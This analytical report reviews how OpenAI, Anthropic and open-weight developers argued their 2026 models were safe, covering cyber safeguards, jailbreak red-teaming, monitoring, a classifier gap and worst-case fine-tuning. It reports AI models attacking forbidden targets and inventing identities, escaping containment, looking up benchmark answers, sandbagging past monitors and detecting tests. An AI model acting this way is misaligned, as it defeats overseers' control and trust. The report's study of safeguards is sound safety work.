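These successes show that Astra has the capability, whereas a failed test can result from poor prompting or deliberate underperformance. It is still unclear whether the results meet the framework's definition, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems and "all" severity levels. OpenAI's experts reported on one browser and one operating system. In tests that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

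OpenAI was right to classify Astra as Critical without waiting for stronger evidence, although a strict reader could have concluded that it was still just short of that level. Seven failures in seven attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 35% on challenges of that kind (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05), and the framework lets the company use its overall judgement. The classification also brought OpenAI extra costs and a delay, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

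### Protections for the public, vetted users and staff

The framework lists three claims a developer can make about malicious users: they can't get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will stop them before they do too much damage, or the people with access won't misuse it. OpenAI relied on all three, to different degrees for different users.

| Users | Main protections | Evidence that OpenAI reports | Weakness that OpenAI acknowledges |
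|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Refusal training, classifiers, account bans | The model refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for Sol | Some universal jailbreaks probably exist |
| Vetted users | Identity checks, stronger account security, monitoring, remaining blocks | The model completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of unrestricted hacking help | Someone may steal an account or go beyond the approved work |
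| OpenAI's staff | Encrypted model files, isolated environments, monitoring of all work with tools | A monitor with a full view caught nearly all the sabotage in one set of tests | Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alert |

In the public version of Astra, one set of classifiers monitors patterns inside the model as it writes. If the patterns suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. Other classifiers scan each conversation and send suspicious ones to a slower model that reasons about OpenAI's rules. Accounts that look risky get a version of Astra that refuses a wider range of requests.

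OpenAI tested these defences with automated red-teaming that used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. Old jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench. New searches found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI put fixes in place. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

The four outside companies found no jailbreaks, or only ones too limited to count, but that is less reassuring because OpenAI's own search succeeded. OpenAI's red team could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which an attacker can't do. Even so, we can't tell from the amount of computing OpenAI used how long a skilled attacker would need, and the delay-based argument for the safeguards depends on that figure.

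Cyber misuse leaves much less time for detection than biological misuse. In its argument about biological weapons, Anthropic assumes that a novice needs weeks or months of help, but Astra produced its operating-system exploit in under 12 hours. Someone with a working jailbreak might therefore get an exploit before anyone at OpenAI noticed, and banning the account afterwards would not retrieve the exploit. The safety of the public release depends mostly on blocking such answers in real time. Monitoring helps mainly against longer campaigns, such as an attempt to get from a single exploit to control of a power grid.

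The AI Lab Watch critic was more relaxed about this danger in 2025. In its discussion of cyber thresholds, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company can withdraw its model, since small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse. This argument is reasonable for releasing a High model but weaker for a Critical one, because the first serious misuse could already be large-scale. In one of OpenAI's own scenarios, an exploit spreads by itself through widely used software.

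### What vetted users receive

Vetted security workers can apply for a setting called Daybreak Blue, which removes many of the restrictions. It has a large effect on what Astra will do:

| Task | Completed in the default version | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test an organisation's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

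The benchmark results that OpenAI published on September 1 also show Astra's performance with Daybreak Blue, not in the default version. Vetted users can therefore get much of the ability that led OpenAI to classify the model as Critical. For these users, the safety argument depends largely on who they are. OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to expand access in phases. Individuals as well as organisations can apply, which helps independent researchers but makes it harder for OpenAI to keep the group small and know its members well.

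OpenAI justifies this access by its value to defenders, who need to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The tests give this some support, since OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it found in the browser and operating system, and sent the findings to the maintainers.

This is a better argument for Daybreak Blue than for the public release. A defender often has to demonstrate an exploit to convince a busy maintainer that a flaw is urgent, and the default version almost always declines to write one. OpenAI expected the safeguards to obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted. Ordinary programmers still benefit if Astra helps them understand and repair their own code, and many would never apply to a special programme. But the framework does not list benefits among the factors the Safety Advisory Group weighs. The test is whether the risk is low enough,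 so even a large benefit to defenders couldn't make up for inadequate safeguards.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

OpenAI also had to consider that Astra might attack a system without any malicious user. A developer can argue that a weaker model is unable to carry out a serious attack by itself. A Critical model has that ability almost by definition, so OpenAI argued instead that Astra would behave properly and that monitors would catch it if it didn't.

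In one test, OpenAI took the hardest hacking problems from the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra's behaviour raised 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute got a less comforting result from a similar test. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%), sometimes inventing identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might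 be fake, so it might behave better in reality. But it might also wrongly decide that a real system is a simulation, as other companies' models have done.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with Astra. In half of the samples at the highest reasoning effort, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

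Monitoring is supposed to cover the remaining risk, but OpenAI admits that monitoring has become harder. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra writes less of it, can do more without it, and is much better at controlling what it contains. In one comparison, Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, and monitors worked much better when they also had access to its actions. However, the monitoring of customers' use runs while the model is working, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

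These findings also weaken the inability arguments that OpenAI still makes for Astra. OpenAI concluded that the model was below Critical for biological weapons and below High for automated AI research. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, well below OpenAI's warning line of 0.75. But when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". There is no evidence that Astra did this in the biology tests, and it scored similarly to Sol on several of them. The cyber finding doesn't have this problem because it is based on what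 the model succeeded in doing.

### The autumn pause and the move to safety cases

On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. OpenAI then had to pause by itself because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it recounts in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

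During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November 18 it had introduced safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and one before public release. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

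The pause is not evidence that the public version of Astra was unsafe. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI points out that models in research may not have finished their safety training and run under different conditions from released ones.

It does count against the part of OpenAI's case about containing models inside the company. On August 18, OpenAI had described network controls that should keep a model from reaching the internet through a single break-in. A month later, a model reached the internet. When OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the rebuilt environment, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Finding those routes before an accident is good practice, but the results suggest that OpenAI was too confident in August about how well it could contain such models.

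The November reviews could improve later release decisions, since they cover the step from staff use to public release. They came too late for the original Astra, which OpenAI released on the basis of an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI has published only a summary of that report because the full version contains details that could help attackers. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't judge the whole argument from the summary.

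Outside opinion of OpenAI's caution was partly favourable. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* said this might be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk, and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision in February to drop a commitment to pause. A more thorough assessment may come from Apollo, METR and two other organisations. OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that they would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

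## 133 million unfiltered exchanges: what finding no misuse can show

Developers can also defend a model by pointing out that many people have used it and nobody seems to have caused a catastrophe. Anthropic had to weigh evidence of this kind in August 2026, when it disclosed that a safeguard failure had let a large group of people use Claude for eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It had searched the conversations to find out whether anyone had taken advantage.

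The people with this access were contractors who talk to models and judge their answers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. The Next Web reports that there were about 50,000 of them and that they generated around 133 million exchanges. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026. Most of the contractors could talk to Claude freely rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. During the same months, Anthropic was paying outsiders to look for ways past the classifiers.

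The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the contractors' requests never reached the company's usual reviews. The raw transcripts survived, but they would be reviewed only if someone thought to go back to them.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that its CB-1 threshold describes. It also admitted that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them. The job would have been good cover, because red-teamers were expected to ask dangerous questions.

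### The search

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through everything people had typed during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Where the flagged transcripts came from | Flagged | Staff then read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
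| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, meaning that the same work could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason depends on attackers needing weeks of help, which is doubtful for a skilled person stuck on one step.

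For a sample of 30 transcripts, the calculation that applied to the 16 answers in Anthropic's staff survey gives an upper limit on the rate of real misuse of a little under one in ten. The sample therefore can't rule out misuse in up to about 34 of the 378 transcripts. Such a high number is very unlikely for other reasons, but these transcripts were the best place for an attacker to hide. One person could have read the remaining 348 in 58 hours, at ten minutes each.

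Reading the exchanges might not have shown whether anyone was misusing the model, since a real tester and an attacker with a tester's job would ask much the same questions. Anthropic would also have needed to compare the questions with each person's assigned work and look for people who kept asking after finishing it.

### Counting people instead of messages

Statisticians have a shortcut for limits of this kind. If none of *n* independent trials produces an event, the 95% upper limit on the chance *p* of an event in each trial is approximately

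p = 3 / n

for any large *n*. This is the rule of three. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, a doctor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such patients would have one.

The value of *n* in the rule should be 50,000, the number of contractors, because the 133 million exchanges aren't independent trials. The average contractor had about 2,660 of them, and whether someone wants to build a weapon depends on the person. More exchanges from one contractor provide no new evidence about the other 49,999. The rule therefore gives a limit of 3 in 50,000 people, or about 1 in 17,000. Applying it to all the exchanges would give an unjustified limit of one misuse in 44 million exchanges.

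This limit still assumes that the search would have caught every misuser. If it would catch only a share *d* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). The same share determines how strongly a clean result favours "nobody misused the model" over "one person did". A clean result is certain if there was no misuser and has a chance of 1 − *d* if there was one, so the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − *d*). The last column below starts from an invented 10% chance that there was one misuser:

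| Chance that the search catches a misuser | Upper limit on the rate, per 50,000 people | Likelihood ratio for "nobody" | Chance of a misuser after a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 10 to 1 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 6 | 2 to 1 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 30 | 1.1 to 1 | 9.1% |

If a search catches half of misusers, finding none is still compatible with a rate of about six misusers per 50,000 people in other groups of the same kind. The limit for the contractors themselves is slightly lower, because such a search would miss all of five misusers only 3% of the time. If the search catches only one misuser in ten, finding none is almost worthless as evidence, however many messages the search covered.

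Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which row applies. Sonnet 5 read every message people sent, so it would probably have caught a contractor who openly asked how to make a weapon. It would have been less likely to catch someone who asked ordinary laboratory questions on different days. The misses may also be related. If Anthropic's instructions to Sonnet 5 overlooked one way of disguising a request, it would have missed everyone who used that disguise, and the true number could be much higher than the table indicates.

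Anthropic could estimate the search's detection rate by counting the red-teaming exercises in which contractors deliberately sought biological help and calculating the share that Sonnet 5 flagged. If there were 500 such exercises (an invented number) and Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of them, the search would catch about three quarters of attempts of that kind. Anthropic could also add disguised requests written by biologists to the transcripts and repeat the search.

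Searching old transcripts can uncover serious problems. In July, Anthropic reviewed its past hacking tests after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to an organisation's real systems. A reviewer can recognise the commands and connections involved in a break-in, but a biologist's question may look the same whatever its purpose.

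thezvi draws a less comforting lesson from the July review, which is that Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins until events at another company made it look. Outsiders also have little chance to check such searches. In a letter of September 2, Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for, and had not addressed his question about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

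### Why Anthropic raised its February rating

Although the search found nothing clearly concerning, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". This makes sense because the rating is about how likely harm was, and there can be a risk of harm even when none occurs.

In February, Anthropic argued that attackers could rarely reach its models without getting past the classifiers. The argument allowed for approved exemptions, but Anthropic now says it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In effect, 50,000 contractors had an exemption, five times the limit Anthropic had set for one large life sciences company. Anthropic had not vetted the contractors itself and had kept no safety logs for them.

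Anthropic also had to lower its opinion of how well it knew its own systems, writing that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This concern can easily outweigh the reassurance from a clean search. For example, if finding this gap had raised Anthropic's estimate of the chance of a large unknown gap from 5% to 30%, and the clean search had halved its estimate of how likely a gap is to lead to an attack, the risk from unknown gaps would still be three times what it had thought (0.30 × ½ is 0.15, compared with 0.05). These figures are invented, but a gap that lasted for nearly all of the classifiers' first year is a good reason to raise the estimated chance of another by a large amount.

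thezvi agrees that other unknown gaps are the right thing to worry about, and would now suspect that a person who claimed to have beaten the classifiers had gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak. This matters for how developers spend their effort. Bounties and red teams measure how hard it is to get past a classifier that is running. To find a place where it isn't running, a developer can send harmless test requests through every route to the model, including those its suppliers use, and check that the classifier blocks them. Anthropic already did this for the cloud services that sell Claude.

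### Clean records and rare disasters

As the loss of the Nimrod showed, a long operating record is weak evidence about the risk of very rare disasters. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how much driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. At the time, there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in America. By the rule of three, the self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

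Catastrophes from biological weapons should be much rarer than fatal road accidents. thezvi reports that Anthropic's August estimate for a catastrophe from novel weapons is 0.2% per year at the high end. Confirming that figure from the record alone would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe (3 ÷ 0.002). By December 2026, models for which developers could no longer rule out help with known biological weapons had been in public use for about a year and a half. A year and a half without a catastrophe rules out only rates above two a year.

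Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, specialists in software reliability, examined a harder version of the problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Aviation authorities wanted some flight-control software to fail less than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer could conclude from a period of flawless operation if they had no other information. If the system has worked for a time *t₀* and every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it will work for a further time *t* is

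t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer can therefore give it only a 50% chance of lasting as long again. After a year and a half without an AI-assisted biological catastrophe, the formula gives a 13% chance of avoiding one for the next ten years.

Hardly anyone believes the danger is that great, and for good reasons. Few people want to cause a pandemic, the laboratory work is difficult, and models have safeguards. But those reasons come from outside the record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that anyone who is very confident after a short trial must have been nearly as confident before it. A developer who says its model is safe because nothing has happened is relying on those reasons, and should present the evidence for them.

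The same problem limits what Anthropic can learn from its 50,000 contractors, even with a perfect search. If one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon given the chance, a group of that size has a 95% chance of containing no such person. If the rate were one in 100,000, the chance would still be 61%. Finding no misuse therefore favours the lower rate by only about 1.6 to 1. Yet among 100 million users of a public model, the lower rate implies 100 such people and the higher rate implies 1,000.

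### Hidden attempts, delayed harm and stronger models

AI developers are in some ways worse off than the car makers. Fatal crashes become known, so Kalra and Paddock could assume that their count was complete, but attackers try not to be noticed. Attacks, unlike car failures, are also deliberate. Attackers may wait for a better model, and they can concentrate on a weakness once they hear of it. There is no sign that anyone had publicized the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms, so the search shows at most what ordinary contractors did there, not what would have happened if people looking for an unfiltered model had heard of it.

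Harm may also occur long after a model has helped an attacker. If an attacker needs a year (an invented figure) of laboratory work after the last useful answer, any attack visible by December 2026 would have to depend on help from before December 2025. Only about the first six months of Claude Opus 4's public use would then count as a test. The later months, when more people had access to better models, would not yet provide any evidence.

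Most importantly, the models keep changing, and most of the record comes from models weaker than the ones it is supposed to justify. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can't give the same assurance about today's models. A car maker that replaced its software every few months would have to restart its count of miles with each version, unless it could show that the new version was at least as safe as the old one. With AI models, greater ability is a reason to expect the new version to be less safe.

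thezvi adds a point about human behaviour. Very few people want to carry out such attacks, and most people who could do something never get round to it. It is therefore likely that nobody will use a model this way until well after models have made it possible. If that is right, the record will look just as clean in the years after the danger appears as in the years before.

### The biological misuse that Anthropic found

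Some misuse does come to light. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, describes five cases of biological research that it considered worrying:

| Subject of the research | What Claude helped with | What the biological classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later, editing of research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
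| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox, evade immunity | A complete grant application, in about an hour | Did not block it |
| An atlas of animal venoms and a system for improving toxins | Developing both | Mostly let the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Design work and progress reports | Mostly let the work through |

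Anthropic describes the people in these five cases as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. Much of the research could lead to vaccines or medicines, and the venom project was explicitly looking for painkillers. Anthropic was often suspicious because of the setting. People were using the models from regions where the company doesn't offer them, through resellers or disguised connections, and some of the work had links to military or state programmes. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and of viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

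The cases show why the contractor search could have a low detection rate. Someone who read the orthopoxvirus application without knowing about the covert reseller behind it could easily have thought it harmless. Anthropic warns that attackers who openly state their malice are usually unsophisticated, and that some researchers may not know what their work is for. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive research. The contractor search started from the text of each conversation, and the handful of dual-use conversations it found are the kind whose intent is hard to judge from text.

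A group in northern Yemen concealed its work on conventional weapons in another way. It used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and split the work across many sessions, so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. A reviewer who judged each transcript separately could miss a project like this.

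The threat report also makes the earlier lack of public reports less reassuring. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no company had ever publicly shared evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Companies weren't publishing what they found, so the absence of such reports before September 2026 doesn't show that they had found nothing.

The report also contains reassuring evidence. None of the five cases involves a novice trying to make a known weapon, which the classifiers are mainly meant to prevent. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the classifiers limited the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose help Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian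 science.

Finding misuse doesn't always end it. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developers had already been sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. They then used Claude to write much of the code for routing biology questions to more permissive models, describing the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. If a company finds no misuse, the reason may therefore be only that users sent their dangerous questions to another company's model.

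Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone can't separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, and that such abilities can be offered safely only to trusted users. The cases support the first conclusion well but the second less clearly, because researchers at credible institutions did much of the work that worried Anthropic. Vetting would have to consider what an institution does as well as whether it is real, and a company may be unable to find out about a secret programme.

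### Why the record is more useful for cyberattacks

There is plenty of AI misuse in computer crime, so nobody has to argue from its absence. Anthropic describes an operator it links to Russian intelligence who targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. The operator also stole more than 300,000 national identity records in one North African country.

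Criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group worked on a similar scale. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Another collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. One attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack more organisations.

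A developer can't claim that its safeguards prevent AI-assisted break-ins, but it can measure whether they reduce them, because victims notice missing data, criminals demand ransoms, and an attack may take hours rather than years. To use invented figures, if there were 100 such break-ins a month and a new safeguard cut the number to 70, the fall would be three times the size of ordinary random variation (about √100, or 10). A few months of data could therefore reveal a real improvement. If a safeguard instead cut the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, there would almost certainly be no catastrophes either before or after the change, so the record couldn't reveal the improvement.

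The comparison also shows that hackers, spies and weapons engineers use commercial AI, often from places where the company forbids it. This weakens one optimistic explanation of the biological record, that people with harmful plans don't use commercial AI. If few people seek help with biological weapons, the more likely reasons are that few people want such weapons and that the work remains difficult, though better models could make it easier.

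This evidence doesn't carry over to the rarest cyberattacks. Thousands of thefts provide a good estimate of next year's thefts, but hardly any information about the chance that someone will shut down a country's power grid. The most capable hacking models are also too new to have much of a record.

### What wide use can establish

The best argument for using the record as evidence is that it tests attackers and safeguards together, under conditions a red team can't fully reproduce. In a safety case, experts have to guess how many people will try to misuse a model, how long they will persist and which methods they will use. In actual use, attackers decide these things themselves, and they may choose methods that no expert thought of. The record also tests the safeguards that society already has, such as laboratory suppliers who check their customers.

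Wide use without a catastrophe can rule out the more alarming forecasts. A forecast of three AI-assisted biological catastrophes a year from May 2025 implies only about a 1% chance of reaching December 2026 without one (e^(−3 × 1.5) ≈ 0.01). Nobody has reported one, so that forecast was almost certainly wrong. The record is similarly good evidence against the idea that a capable chatbot quickly makes mass murder common. If 100 million people use a model for a year and none carries out a biological attack, the rate is probably below 3 per 100 million users per year, provided that any attacks would have been visible by then.

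The contractor search also provides some useful evidence about groups with special access. If 1 in 10,000 contractors had misused the model, there would have been about five misusers. A perfect search would have had less than a 1% chance of finding none, so a developer with a clean result from such a search could confidently reject that rate. If the search catches only half of misusers, the chance of finding none rises to 8%, which is too high to confidently reject the rate. Anthropic could make the clean result much more informative simply by measuring how good the search was.

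Watching what happens is often the best available method for assessing harms that are frequent, visible and limited. A developer can give a model to a small group, check for problems and then admit more people. By the rule of three, if 10,000 users cause no incidents and the developer would have noticed any, doubling the number of users should lead to no more than about six incidents, and expanding to a million users should lead to no more than about 300. That may be acceptable if an incident is a fraudulent email, but not if a single incident could start a pandemic.

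For the rarest harms, developers can learn more by counting the events that would have to come first. Nimrod aircraft leaked fuel many times before one caught fire, and a rising number of leaks could have warned the air force before any crash. For AI, such events include people persistently seeking blocked biological help, banned users returning with new accounts, and the discovery of routes to a model where a classifier is switched off. These happen often enough to count. Anthropic's figure of 35 research efforts in 30 days is one such count, but a single month can't show a trend. If the company repeated the search monthly with the same method, and published both the results and the share of planted test cases the search caught, outsiders could see whether the danger was growing before anyone was hurt.

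## gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro: releasing weights that cannot be recalled

Anthropic could search eleven months of its contractors' conversations because they had all taken place on systems it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do the same, because once it publishes the model's parameters, or weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the conversations.

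Most of the arguments that replaced inability arguments depend on that control. A classifier can't block a dangerous answer from a copy that runs without it. The developer can't ban accounts or vet users. If a tester finds a fault, the developer can repair the next version but not the copies people already have, so it hardly matters how quickly the developer notices. Refusal training stays in the weights, but people can undo it by training the model further. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, described refusal training as often easy to reverse. Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests of leading open models for hacking ability.

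The developer also can't stop a released model that misbehaves without a malicious user. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI could pause its own models after a similar escape, but Moonshot can't pause copies that other people run.

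A model's size offers a little protection. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they need about 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, so it takes more than ten Nvidia H200 chips to hold them. Most people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which could still filter requests and ban users. But attackers can choose a host that does neither, or rent the hardware and run the model themselves.

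A developer that wants to publish weights can still argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous even after an attacker modifies it, that it never learned the dangerous material, or that similar models are already available.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it argued that the model was safe mainly because its capabilities were limited. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates describe the model as released, whereas a determined attacker would modify it first. They therefore trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it.

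Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on collections of expert questions and on laboratory instructions containing planted mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They left out automated AI research because they thought gpt-oss was nowhere near that threshold.

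They compared the result with three Chinese open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High thresholds. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

| Field | Effect of the extra training | Comparison with o3 | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Large gains, partly because the model stopped refusing | One point better on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and worse on the other three; about equal on SecureBio's tests | Still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions |
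| Hacking | Little or none | Equal or worse on every test | Completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints |

This is still an inability argument. It has the form

attacker's best version ≤ OpenAI's modified version ≤ o3 < High

and the conclusion fails if any of the three steps does. The last step rests on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3, which came from ordinary capability tests. The margin there may have been small for biology, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High only a month before. Wallace and colleagues measured the middle step directly. It holds only approximately, because of the one benchmark on which gpt-oss came out ahead and because some of the results were uncertain by several percentage points.

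The first step has to hold for everything attackers might do with the weights. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that testers lose most of their advantages over attackers once the attackers have the weights. OpenAI responded by using its own best training methods, which few criminals in 2025 could have matched. That is a strong answer for the time of release, but attackers can keep the weights for years. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that they had used fairly simple tools and small sets of training data.

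Most of gpt-oss's failures on the hacking tests had little to do with computer security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Better scaffolding developed after release might correct these habits and raise the score sharply, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it could make 367 attempts at each. They thought needing so many attempts would deter an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed on a live system, but not a well-funded group looking for flaws in published code on its own computers. The second kind of attack gets easier every year as computing gets cheaper.

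The study was still a real improvement on counting refusals, and it gave good reason to think that gpt-oss was not very dangerous in 2025. The method can't justify releasing a model that has the dangerous ability, because a thorough worst-case test would find it. Wallace and colleagues expected tests to start finding it before long, and wrote that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

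### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer could try to build a strong model that lacks only the dangerous knowledge. Of all the safeguards for AI, this comes closest to removing the hazard, the approach nuclear regulators prefer most. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Deep Ignorance* by training several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons.

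O'Brien and colleagues' filter works in two stages. First, a simple program approves any document that contains fewer than two words from a list that includes terms such as "pathogen". This clears more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then determines which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

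O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general abilities.

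Then O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the missing subject matter, as an attacker might. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the rival safeguards.

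This is the best published evidence that a safeguard can survive the release of the weights, but the simulated attack was modest. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $140 at an assumed $4 per chip per hour. The budget in OpenAI's study was a million dollars or more. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of training could easily run thousands more. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good training material, since the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. That would stop most individuals, but a state weapons programme already employs people who could write the material.

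The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and they answered questions well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. A second technique, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, made this harder, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

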